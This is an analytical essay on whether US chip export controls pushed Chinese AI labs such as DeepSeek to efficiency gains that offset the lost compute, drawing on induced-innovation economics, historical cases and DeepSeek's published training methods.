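# Does a shortage of computing power drive AI labs to efficiency gains that make up for it?

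## What exactly is claimed when people say that scarce compute breeds innovation?

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese research lab owned by a hedge fund, released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American models of mid-2024. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store within a week, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". DeepSeek had put the cost of its main training run at less than $6 million. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and many commentators concluded that the restrictions had driven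 Chinese engineers to invent methods that need fewer chips.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think-tank commentary from the same week, concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation". People who repeat the phrase may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Compute and efficiency

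Compute is the computing work that goes into AI models, and also the hardware that does it. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a large training run takes trillions of trillions of them. A lab uses compute in three ways. It first runs experiments, which mostly means training smaller models to find out which ideas work. It then trains the final model in one long run. After release, it runs the model to answer users, which engineers call inference.

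Public argument about DeepSeek often treated these as the same thing. The well-known cost figure of $5.576 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. That run used 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, priced at $2 an hour. The figure excludes the earlier experiments. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher quoted by CSIS, called counting the final run alone "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". The distinction also matters for scarcity, since a lab may own enough chips for one good training run but too few to test its ideas or serve its customers.

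Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new method needs a quarter of that. The compute-equivalent gain is then 4, because a lab using the old method would need four times as much compute to match the new one. Effective compute is always measured relative to a baseline. With the old method as the baseline, a lab that uses the new method and has 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute has 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The factor of 4 applies to that test and that size of run, and it might differ for a much larger run.

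The lab can now train the old model for a quarter of the price, or spend its whole budget on a better one. Dario Amodei, who heads the American lab Anthropic, says companies usually choose the better model because smarter systems are so valuable that firms put all their savings into training them, and often raise their spending as well. This is why more efficient methods did not lead American labs to cancel their data centres, and why a very efficient lab may want chips as much as before.

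### Three claims in one sentence

The first claim, *inducement*, is that labs short of chips innovate more than they would have with all the chips they wanted. Brookings argues that plentiful computing power relieves engineers of the pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not fill more buildings with top chips, so they focused on training efficiently.

*Offset* is a claim about size, that the additional efficiency is large enough to replace the missing hardware. It comes in degrees, and one can speak of a tenth or a half of the loss. The Brookings commentary goes further than full replacement. It suggests that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, which would require an offset of more than 100 percent. (Brookings make this conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and add that the controls backfire "in some respects".)

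The remaining claim is that methods labs develop while chips are scarce should make AI capabilities spread faster once chips are plentiful again. In the Brookings version, China benefits because it will one day make its own leading chips and will then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. In a broader version, anyone who can read a technical paper also benefits.

A shortage of compute can easily lead to efficiency gains that don't make up for it. For example, losing four fifths of its chips might push a lab to find methods that save a fifth of its compute.

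Whether offset can be true without inducement depends on the comparison. A lab that would have found a fourfold saving in any circumstances will match a rival that has four times its hardware and older methods. Relative to that rival, the saving has made up for the missing chips. But with more chips, the same lab would have had both the chips and the saving, so relative to that alternative the shortage has set it back as much as one would expect. Judging a policy or forecasting the effects of a shortage requires the second comparison. In that comparison, offset means the share of a hardware loss made up by efficiency gains the lab would not otherwise have made, and without inducement that share is zero by definition.

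Spread can happen without the other two, since a method discovered by a well-supplied lab will also spread if somebody publishes it. US firms, which the controls had never restricted, were adapting DeepSeek's techniques within months of R1. The other two also don't guarantee spread, because a constrained lab may keep its methods secret, or the methods may fix a problem that better chips do not have. The analyst Ben Thompson has pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit machines with slow connections between chips. A technique of that kind loses some of its value once faster connections are available.

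### Why rising efficiency settles nothing

The usual argument for all three claims starts from the observation that a lab under restrictions became much more efficient, but every serious lab becomes more efficient every year. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and growing computing resources a factor of 4.6, for a combined factor of 13.8. CSIS therefore treats DeepSeek's technical gains as the continuation of an old trend, and is surprised only that a Chinese lab produced them.

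An example with invented hardware figures shows how far the plain observation can mislead. A lab has 100 units of hardware and an efficiency of 1, which gives it 100 units of effective compute. It then loses three quarters of its chips, while methods across the industry improve threefold in a year, as in the Epoch AI estimate.

| One year later | Hardware | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
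| No loss, usual progress | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Loss, usual progress | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Loss, some induced innovation | 25 | 4.5 | 112.5 |
| Loss, full offset | 25 | 12 | 300 |

If the lab makes only the usual progress, a journalist could truthfully report that it tripled its efficiency under sanctions, even though the sanctions induced none of that gain. If the shortage also induces some innovation, the lab has 112.5 units of effective compute, compared with the 300 it would have had with its chips. At the usual rate of progress it would have been 225 units short, and the extra innovation has recovered 37.5 of them, or one sixth. This case is more deceptive because the lab now has more effective compute than the 100 units it had before it lost its chips, so anyone who compares it with its own past will think it has made up the whole loss.

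The example also understates the constrained lab's difficulty, because it assumes that no lab's hardware grows. If a competitor's hardware grows 4.6-fold in a year and its efficiency triples, a lab whose stock of chips stays the same has to raise its efficiency 13.8-fold to keep level.

Shortage may still induce efficiency gains, since a lab that is exactly on trend might have fallen behind it if chips had been easy to get. But given the trend, anyone who credits the shortage has to show that the lab made more progress than it otherwise would have, and comparing the lab before and after the shortage isn't enough to show this.

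### Which scarcity?

The shortage behind the argument comes from American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In October 2022 BIS barred China from buying chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of chip-to-chip connections, which ruled out Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose connections it slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025); DeepSeek used the H800. BIS extended the ban to these chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which Washington began to license in 2025 and approved for sale that August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. President Trump later made a much larger concession by agreeing to sales of the more powerful H200. In January, BIS's *Revision to License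 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for such chips, with a presumption of denial for anything stronger. By May 2026 the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. But in November Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, and Washington still bans its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. A rule in force since November 19 also restricts renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese-headquartered firms have 90 days to obtain a licence. In early December, congressional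 leaders cleared three further chip-control bills for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Controls of this sort restrict Chinese labs but leave American ones supplied, or even better supplied than before. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Chinese firms get 24 percent of their AI computing power from rented chips abroad. Under the November rule, much of that capacity, a good part of it in Malaysia, may go to American customers. A constrained lab can still read better-supplied labs' papers and train its own models on the outputs of theirs, so some of its efficiency may have come from labs that were never short of computing power. Its rivals also keep improving,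 so it falls behind if it does not improve too.

General scarcity would affect every lab. This could happen if TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the H200 for Nvidia, lost a major factory, or if memory chips ran short worldwide. Prices would rise for everyone, so many more engineers would have a reason to economise, but there would be no well-supplied lab left to borrow methods from. The pace of the whole field would then be what matters, whereas under selective scarcity it is the gap between competitors. DeepSeek's record is evidence about selective scarcity, and it applies to a worldwide shortage only with additional assumptions about where new methods come from.

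The two kinds can overlap. The BIS rule of January 2026 requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American buyers. It also limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers receive. These conditions make sense only if supply could also run short in the United States.

Some of China's shortage comes from Beijing rather than Washington. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, wanting to reduce its dependence on American technology. Chinese labs are short of chips whichever government is responsible, but if their own government keeps chips out, ending the American controls would not by itself end the shortage.

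A lab's response to a shortage also depends on how long it expects the shortage to last. A lab that expects new chips in six months may simply wait or use its stockpile, whereas rewriting software and redesigning models around weak hardware brings benefits over years. Chinese labs have had little basis for predicting how long a shortage would last. The H800 was legal for about a year, the H20 was restricted and then allowed again within months, and the H200 trade lasted less than a year from the January rule to Nvidia's withdrawal. The severity of the shortage changed too. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the January change reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. Such reversals make it hard to tell which shortage, if any, prompted a given method.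 They also make the claim about spread hard to test, because it concerns what happens after supply recovers, and legal supply of the Blackwell and Rubin generations to China has never begun.

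## When does scarcity of an input encourage innovation, according to economics?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks called a change in the relative prices of inputs "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that economises on whatever has become relatively expensive. The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American factories mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites the economic historian Robert Allen's example of the spinning jenny, which spread rapidly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where the labour it saved was cheap.

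Hicks's argument has a gap, though, because the value of saving chips depends on how much a firm spends on them in total, not only on their price. A firm wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on salaries is worth as much as a dollar saved on chips. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on chips. A method that saves a tenth of its chips is worth $8 million. If the price of chips doubles and the lab still buys as many, the method is worth $16 million, as Hicks would expect. But if the lab can get only a quarter as many chips at the doubled price, its chip bill falls to $40 million, and the method is worth only $4 million because there are fewer chips to save.

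MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change explains which inputs inventors choose to work on. Inventors who design machines for a particular input earn more when the goods made from it sell at a high price (the price effect) and when there is a lot of the input for their machines to process (the market-size effect). Scarcity strengthens the price effect and weakens the market-size effect. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, buyers switch readily, so prices of goods made from the scarce input cannot rise much and inventors turn to the abundant input. If it is below 1, inventors turn to the scarce input. So if weak chips can readily replace strong ones, engineers who cannot get strong chips should mostly work on making weak chips usable.

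All this concerns the direction of innovation. A lab might double its work on efficiency by moving engineers from other projects, without innovating more in total.

### Acemoglu's theorem

Acemoglu (2010) studies when scarcity raises the level of technology. In his main model, a supplier decides how advanced a technology to develop. More advanced versions cost more, so the supplier stops when a further improvement would cost more than the value it adds. If fewer workers are available to use the technology, the supplier will go further than before only if the next improvement has become more valuable.

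According to the theorem, labour scarcity encourages innovation when improvements in technology reduce the marginal product of labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker. Acemoglu calls such technology strongly labour-saving. If improvements raise the marginal product of labour, the technology is strongly labour-complementary, and scarcity discourages innovation. This is because the effect of better technology on the value of one more worker equals the effect of one more worker on the value of better technology. So if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, having fewer workers makes better technology more valuable.

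This condition is hard to meet. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula that multiplies together powers of the inputs, better technology makes every worker more productive, so scarcity of labor always discourages innovation. Machines that take over workers' tasks are more likely to meet the condition, because an extra worker adds less when a machine can already do the job. In Acemoglu's numerical example of such an economy, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. Employment falls by nearly half, from 1/64 to 1/125, and the technology variable rises by about 7 percent, from 3/4 to 4/5.

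In Acemoglu's analysis, a shortage can cause a technological advance only if firms were investing too little to begin with, which bears on the suggestion that export controls accelerate China's progress. If firms choose their own technology in a competitive market and nobody else benefits from it, they will already have chosen whatever maximises their net output. A shortage may change their choice, but the new technology would have been worse at the old level of supply, so Acemoglu does not count it as an advance. Underinvestment is quite possible in AI, because a lab that publishes its methods, or whose rivals copy them, collects only part of their value and may do less efficiency work than would be best for the whole industry.

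### A derivation for compute

The following derivation applies the theorem to a single lab. It is a simple illustration and does not appear in Acemoglu's paper.

Let C be the lab's physical compute and A its algorithmic efficiency, so that its effective compute is x = AC. The lab gets value F(x) from effective compute, and this value rises with x but ever more slowly. Reaching efficiency A costs K(A), and each further unit of efficiency costs at least as much as the last. The lab chooses A to maximise F(AC) − K(A).

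The benefit of a small gain in efficiency is the derivative of F(AC) with respect to A, which is C·F′(x). Differentiating again, this time with respect to C, shows how the benefit changes with the supply of compute:

F′(x) + x·F″(x) = F′(x)·(1 − h), where h = −x·F″(x)/F′(x)

When effective compute rises by 1 percent, the value of the next unit falls by about h percent. If h is above 1, the expression is negative, so losing compute makes efficiency work more valuable and the lab does more of it. If h is below 1, losing compute leads the lab to do less efficiency work.

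Three forms of F illustrate the possibilities. If F = −x^(−b), with b positive, value approaches a ceiling and h is 1 + b, so scarcity encourages efficiency work. If F = log x, every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of value and h is 1, so scarcity has no effect on efficiency work. If F = x^b, with b between 0 and 1, value grows without limit and h is 1 − b, so scarcity discourages efficiency work.

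The table gives an example of each. The lab starts with A and C both equal to 1, then loses three quarters of its chips. The cost of efficiency rises with the square of A. The last column shows a different lab, which can buy unlimited chips at a fixed price and whose efficiency quadruples.

| Value of effective compute | h | Efficiency after the loss | Effective compute after the loss | Chips bought if efficiency quadruples |
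|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/x | 2 | 1.59 | 0.40 | half as many |
| log x | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | the same number |
| √x | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.16 | four times as many |

With −1/x, the shortage leads the lab to raise its efficiency by 59 percent. The lab keeps 40 percent of its effective compute instead of the 25 percent it would have kept without the gain, so the gain makes up for about a fifth of the loss. With √x, the lab cuts back its efficiency work, so its effective compute falls further than it would have from the loss of chips alone.

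In this model the offset never reaches 100 percent. With fewer chips, each further unit of effective compute takes more efficiency work, so the lab always ends up with less effective compute than before. The offset comes close to 100 percent only when h is very large, which is the most favourable case for the view that scarcity encourages innovation. This could describe a lab that must match a rival's model to win any customers and gains little by doing better, provided that matching it is still worth the effort.

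It is hard to say which form fits real labs. In training, a model's prediction error tends to fall towards a floor as a small power of compute, which resembles the first form with a small b. A lab that cared only about prediction error would therefore have an h slightly above 1. With b at 0.1, losing three quarters of its chips would raise its efficiency by only about 7 percent. But labs sell products, and customers may highly value a modest reduction in error. Amodei observes that companies often spend more on training as methods improve, which suggests an h below 1.

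The last column of the table is about rebound, the rise in total use of a resource after it is used more efficiently. A lab that pays a price p for compute chooses C to maximise F(AC) − pC. The effect of higher efficiency on its demand for chips has the same sign as F′(x)·(1 − h), so demand rises if h is below 1 and falls if h is above 1. Scarcity encourages efficiency under the opposite condition to rebound, when h is above 1. The model therefore can't explain how shortages could push a lab towards efficiency while efficiency makes the same lab want more chips. One possible explanation from outside the model is that h changes with the amount of compute a lab has. Another is that cheaper AI attracts new developers and users, which could raise total demand for chips even if each existing lab bought fewer.

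F also treats the lab's staff and data as fixed, so it doesn't show the effect of substituting between them and compute. Acemoglu analyses a technology that multiplies the productivity of labour, and his condition also applies to compute. If doubling every input doubles output, scarcity encourages efficiency work only when compute's share of the lab's total costs is below 1 minus the elasticity of substitution, counting each input at its marginal value to the lab. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute has to make up less than half of costs. With an elasticity of 1 or more, scarcity never encourages efficiency work. When the elasticity is below 1, a deeper shortage also raises compute's share, so a moderate shortage might encourage efficiency work while a severe one, where compute limits everything else, might discourage it.

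The model ignores the compute that labs use for experiments when they search for better methods. A shortage therefore also makes efficiency gains harder to find, and h would have to exceed 1 by some margin before scarcity helped. This could be partly offset if a lab that cannot spend its budget on chips hires more engineers, which the model also leaves out. The model assumes that every method has the same effect at every scale, although some save more in larger runs. It also assumes that the lab already knows its best choice, which rules out the Brookings argument that plentiful computing power lets engineers use it carelessly. That argument depends on labs making mistakes that a shortage corrects.

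### Cotton, energy and rare earths

Theory alone cannot settle whether scarcity encourages or discourages innovation, so historical evidence is needed. The best-documented case is the British cotton industry during the American Civil War. Hanlon (2014) reconstructed it in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* from patent records, machinery orders and market prices. In 1860 Britain got 77 percent of its raw cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. After April 1861 the Union navy's blockade cut off much of the American supply, and mills had to use Indian cotton. Existing machines handled Indian cotton badly because its small seeds clung to the fibre and it arrived full of dirt and leaves.

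Hanlon sorted British patents for preparing and spinning cotton into 22 types of technology. Three of them addressed the difficulties of using Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibre; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Before the war, these three types made up 4 to 6 percent of the patents he sorted. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6 percent by 1867. In his main regression, patents in the three types roughly tripled relative to the other 19. Inventors altered carding machines first, since these needed only modified parts, and gin patents peaked a year or two later. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, had made no gins before the war but went through four designs in about four years.

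The new machines appear to have reduced waste. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 percent by 1866–68, a reduction of 19 to 30 percent. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell at the start of the war, then returned to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton had become far more plentiful. Inventors designed little for Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which stayed relatively cheap. In Acemoglu's theory, a lasting increase in the relative supply of an input raises its relative price only if the elasticity of substitution is above 2.

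Total innovation did rise within preparation and spinning, so the war did more than move inventors from one kind of spinning machinery to another. Patents for weaving and for the rest of the economy did not increase, and Hanlon's comparison between technologies cannot show how much the war added to British invention as a whole. The inventions did not make up for the missing cotton. Output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill hands lost work or went on short time. The mills learned to use Indian cotton as a substitute, and the AI counterpart would be software that gets more out of weaker chips. The waste rate for cotton from outside India was 9.6 percent at the start of the war and about 10 percent after it, so the mills did not learn to use American cotton more sparingly, contrary to a literal reading of Hicks. The expectation of lasting scarcity probably also encouraged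 invention. By 1862 some observers believed that Southern cotton might stay scarce for good, whereas Chinese labs have seen the rules on chips change repeatedly.

Research on energy prices covers a longer period. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, which includes both oil shocks. He found that higher energy prices led to significantly more energy-saving patents, and so did more useful existing knowledge, which he measured by how often later patents cited earlier ones. He also found that leaving out the state of knowledge distorts the estimates. The same omission would distort a judgment of DeepSeek, since efficiency was already rising across the field. Because Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, his result shows a change in the direction of innovation rather than its total amount. In a 1999 study of household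 appliances, including air conditioners, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins examined the total more directly. They found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation for some products but had no effect on its overall rate.

If total research effort is fixed, more work on one problem means less on others. Popp and Newell, in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, looked for this crowding out by linking patents to company accounts. They found that additional energy patents displaced other patents at alternative-energy firms but not at car makers. Later inventors cited the new energy patents more often, and in a wider range of fields, than the firms' other patents, so the redirected effort may have been worthwhile even where the total did not rise. Popp and Newell's VoxEU summary, *Where does energy R&D come from?*, contrasts two climate models that treat crowding out very differently. William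 Nordhaus's model has a fixed supply of researchers and so complete crowding out, and induced innovation matters little in it. In the model by Buonanno and colleagues, energy research and other research reinforce each other, and induced innovation matters much more. An AI lab with a fixed number of good engineers is closer to the Nordhaus case, at least in the short run.

In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, which created a shortage for manufacturers abroad. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found the cut led to new sources of supply and to more innovation worldwide in the industries that use rare earths heavily. This supports the idea that a politically imposed shortage can induce innovation. But total innovation may not have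 risen, since these industries may have drawn researchers from elsewhere. The new supply also makes it hard to tell how much the innovation helped relieve the shortage.

### Firms hit by export controls

A study of thirty semiconductor companies has become a standard citation for the view that chip controls backfire. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article against weakening AI regulation for the sake of competition, cites the study's finding that affected firms had higher research spending and more patent filings. Abiri takes this to suggest that the controls strengthened the firms' competitive capabilities. He presents the study alongside examples of Chinese firms adapting to the controls, so a reader could easily assume that the thirty companies were short of chips.

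CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares spending on research and development (R&D) in the two years before and after each set of controls. It covers chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers in the United States and allied countries. These firms sell chips or the machines that make them, and the controls took away some of their customers. After Washington restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected firms both raised R&D by about 30 percent, and patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected firms and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 controls, affected firms raised R&D by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent. Patent data for the later period were not yet available.

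Schumacher claims only that he found no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation at these firms, and the first explanation he offers for the large increase after 2022 is the AI boom. The companies selling the restricted chips were the ones growing fastest. He also took the thirty firms from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, which favours companies that had done well by then. The study is evidence against predictions that controls would quickly cripple American chip research, but it has no bearing on whether a shortage of chips makes their users more inventive.

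Theory suggests that sellers who lose access to a market will innovate less, because a smaller market lowers the reward for inventing. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, models this effect and concludes that lost Chinese sales reduce American chipmakers' capacity to invest in R&D. This is a projection, whereas Schumacher counted actual spending during an exceptional boom, so both can be right. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a New York Federal Reserve analysis that did not measure innovation but found that export controls had cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion and reduced their bank lending, profits and employment.

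Liu and colleagues study the buyers, whose situation is much closer to that of a constrained lab. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then removed 18 after a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 with firms that had imported only the removed ones. Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap.

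The affected firms' R&D spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the comparison group. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 percent and patents in other fields by 41.6 percent, so total innovation within these firms rose rather than merely shifting toward the controlled products. The effect on the economy as a whole is less certain, because the number of active inventors per firm also rose, by 30.4 percent, and some of them may have come from firms outside the study.

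The comparison is good but imperfect, because officials chose which products to remove partly by their military relevance and by whether China could buy them elsewhere. The two groups of firms may therefore have differed in other ways, which Liu and colleagues checked for by matching similar firms and allowing for their earlier growth and patenting. Government help could also explain the increase in patents. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found sanctioned Russian firms did well after 2014 because of state subsidies, but in China the response was concentrated in firms that the state did not own. Another study that CEPA mentions, covering controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019, found that Chinese manufacturers produced more high-quality innovations, so it is less likely that the increase consisted only of trivial patents.

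This is good evidence that export controls can induce innovation in the country they target. It is much weaker evidence that the innovation makes up for the controls, because patents and R&D spending do not show whether firms recovered what they lost. The broad rise in patenting also suggests that many firms moved into new fields, whereas an AI lab short of chips would have to do the same work with less computing power.

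The strongest response came from Chinese companies that had supplied the controlled products to affected firms before 2007. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, with no significant change in their other patents. The controls had removed their foreign competitors and enlarged their market, so both the price effect and the market-size effect encouraged invention. In today's AI industry, Huawei is in the position of these suppliers because it designs chips to replace Nvidia's, while DeepSeek is in the position of the importers.

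## Which efficient methods did DeepSeek and other constrained labs develop, and what do they save?

DeepSeek publishes a detailed technical report with each of its main models, so outsiders can see how it saves computing resources. Some of its methods reduce the arithmetic needed for training, while others reduce the memory a model needs or the amount of data that chips send each other. Any of these savings can also lower the cost of serving users. Most methods save one resource by using more of another, so their value depends on what a lab is short of. Nearly all the measurements of these savings come from DeepSeek, though anyone can download the models and examine their design.

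These models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer mainly consists of an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Most of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in the feed-forward parts. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token uses every parameter.

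### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides the feed-forward part of a layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the model selects experts for each token. Each expert has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the tokens it handles best. The model compares the token's own vector with each expert's to calculate a score between 0 and 1. It selects the 8 highest-scoring experts out of 256 and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. One additional expert processes every token, so the others don't all have to learn the common material.

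Earlier designs such as Google's GShard used larger experts and sent each token to at most two of them. Smaller experts allow many more combinations for the same amount of computation. A model that sends each token to 2 of 64 experts has 2,016 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and sending each token to 8 of the resulting 256 gives about 410 trillion combinations.

Without some correction, the model tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the chips that hold the others sit idle. Labs usually add a training penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the model chooses, not how much weight their outputs get.

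DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3, a mixture-of-experts model, takes 250 billion FLOP per token. Two dense models need more: 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The saving is therefore almost tenfold against Llama but only 1.6-fold against Qwen. It may also vary with the size of the mixture-of-experts model.

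In return, the model needs more memory and more communication between chips. The chips have to hold every expert, including those that a given token doesn't use. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than eight H100 chips can store. The system also has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Labs usually train models with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. The number of operations stays the same, but each one takes less time, so this saving does not appear in a FLOP count.

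An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so software has to rescale the model's numbers to fit the range. If it uses one scale for a whole matrix, a single unusually large number pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore uses a separate scale for each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results a model calculates for each token) and for each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

The H800 chip adds up the products of 8-bit numbers with only about 14 bits of precision. In DeepSeek's preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. V3's software removes most of this error by copying the running total to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision.

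DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens each. Prediction error differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25 percent, which is within the normal variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues say such comparisons are prohibitively expensive at full scale, so the doubling of speed remains theoretical for V3. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips handle scaling in small groups directly, so a lab that has them gets the benefit without DeepSeek's workaround.

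### Hiding communication on the H800

The H800's links to neighbouring chips were slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, against 900 on the H100. Each chip could therefore send at most 200 gigabytes a second to the other seven chips in its machine, and about 160 in practice. Links to other machines carried only 50 gigabytes a second each way. V3's experts were spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly had to cross these slower links. Without changes, communication would have taken about as much time as calculation.

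DeepSeek reduced the time chips spend waiting for data mainly through a schedule called DualPipe. Training alternates between forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, and backward passes, which work out how to adjust its parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so that chips can calculate for one batch while the other's tokens are moving between them. If communication and calculation take equally long, overlapping them completely halves the total time. The method requires two copies of the model's parameters, and DeepSeek also set aside 20 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

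DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic between machines. A token's eight experts could be on eight different machines, so the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. V3 limits each token to experts on at most four machines. It sends the token to each machine once, and faster links inside the machine carry it to the right chips. V3 also sends tokens to their experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which halves the volume of that traffic. The four-machine limit sometimes excludes experts that would otherwise be chosen, and DeepSeek removed it in V4, which it introduced in 2026.

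V4 overlaps calculation and data transfer in smaller pieces. Its software divides the experts into groups and starts calculating for one group as soon as that group's tokens arrive, while the next group's are still on their way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without such overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. The tests covered Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips.

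The same report calculates that an expert in the larger V4 model performs 6,144 FLOP for every byte it receives or sends. A link that carries one gigabyte a second can therefore keep up with a chip doing about 6.1 trillion FLOP a second, and a faster link would bring little gain. By this reasoning, good software can remove much of the disadvantage of the H800's slower links.

Overlap compensates less for slow links when a single user is waiting for an answer, because it keeps chips busy but doesn't reduce the time each token takes. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the theoretical limit for each answer is 67 tokens a second on V3's network and would be about 1,200 with the much faster links of Nvidia's GB200 system.

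### V3 and Llama compared

A standard estimate of the compute used in a training run is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters that each token uses and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass. For V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A GPU-hour, used below, is one hour of work by one chip. The GPU-hours for Llama come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

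| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.18 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.04 |

Almost all of V3's advantage comes from using fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek and Meta got nearly the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip per hour, even though V3 used 8-bit numbers, which should have made DeepSeek's chips faster. DeepSeek's work on precision and communication therefore did not make its chips more productive than Meta's, but it probably kept them from being much less productive, since running a mixture-of-experts model across slow links could easily have left the chips idle half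 the time.

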